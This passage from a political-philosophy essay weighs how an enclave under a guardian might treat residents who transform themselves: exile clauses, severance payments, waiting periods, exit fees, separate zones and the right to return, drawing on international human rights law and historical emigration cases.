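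A compromise should also take away only what its purpose requires. If a transformed woman would be dangerous on Earth, that is a reason to make her live elsewhere, and perhaps to end her vote in a place where she no longer lives. But she should keep police protection, because leaving her unprotected in space makes nobody on Earth safer. Moravec's clause takes away her residence on Earth, her vote and her police protection, and it is a penalty to the extent that it takes more than safety requires.

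The severance payment can make the clause fairer, depending on its size. Suppose the guardian spends 1 unit a year on each inhabitant and can earn 2% a year on its savings. Then 50 units would support one person forever. If inhabitants can expect to live for many centuries, a guardian that pays a leaver much less than 50 units saves money by sending her away.

International law would count heavily against making the departure permanent. The UN Human Rights Committee says the right to enter one's own country includes the right to remain there, and sees "few, if any" circumstances in which denying entry could be reasonable. It extends the right to people whose state has wrongly stripped them of their nationality. Moravec could answer that the woman gives up her standing voluntarily. But the Lutherans who left Catholic territories also chose their religion, and that doesn't settle whether the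 prince was entitled to make them leave because of it.

### Waiting, paying, moving across town and coming back

A waiting period is the mildest restriction. It gives a surgeon's patients time to find another doctor and the surgeon time to reconsider. Brock compares a delay before emigrating to waiting one's turn to get off a plane, but Oberman objects that people queue so that everybody can get out, whereas compulsory service keeps some people in to help others. A few months of notice is close to a queue, but five years, or any period that officials can extend, is not.

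Exit payments are harder to justify when the leaver has to pay. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education, and many of the Jewish scientists and engineers who had applied to leave could not afford it. Under Brock's tax, by contrast, students agree to the charge beforehand and pay it out of what they earn abroad. But a rich guardian does not need the money, so in most enclaves such a charge could only discourage people from leaving.

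Separate zones would suit most people who want to transform themselves but stay in the enclave. The enclave could reserve some towns for people without enhancements and let enhanced people live in the rest. The committee accepts that a state may limit settlement in areas where indigenous or minority communities live, a fairly close precedent. The schoolteacher would have to move across the river, but she could visit her mother on Sundays and would keep her vote. If the enhanced towns grew, their residents might demand more land, so the founders could guarantee the ordinary towns a fixed share, such as a quarter, however few people lived there. Zones would not contain a mind powerful enough to threaten the whole enclave, so for such a mind "transform, but then leave" remains the better rule.

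That rule would be less harsh if people could return. A woman who had given up her dangerous abilities could move back, and one who had kept them could visit in an ordinary body that the guardian had checked. The council would need to judge each woman by what she could do when she returned, since a ban on anyone who had ever transformed would punish her for having left.
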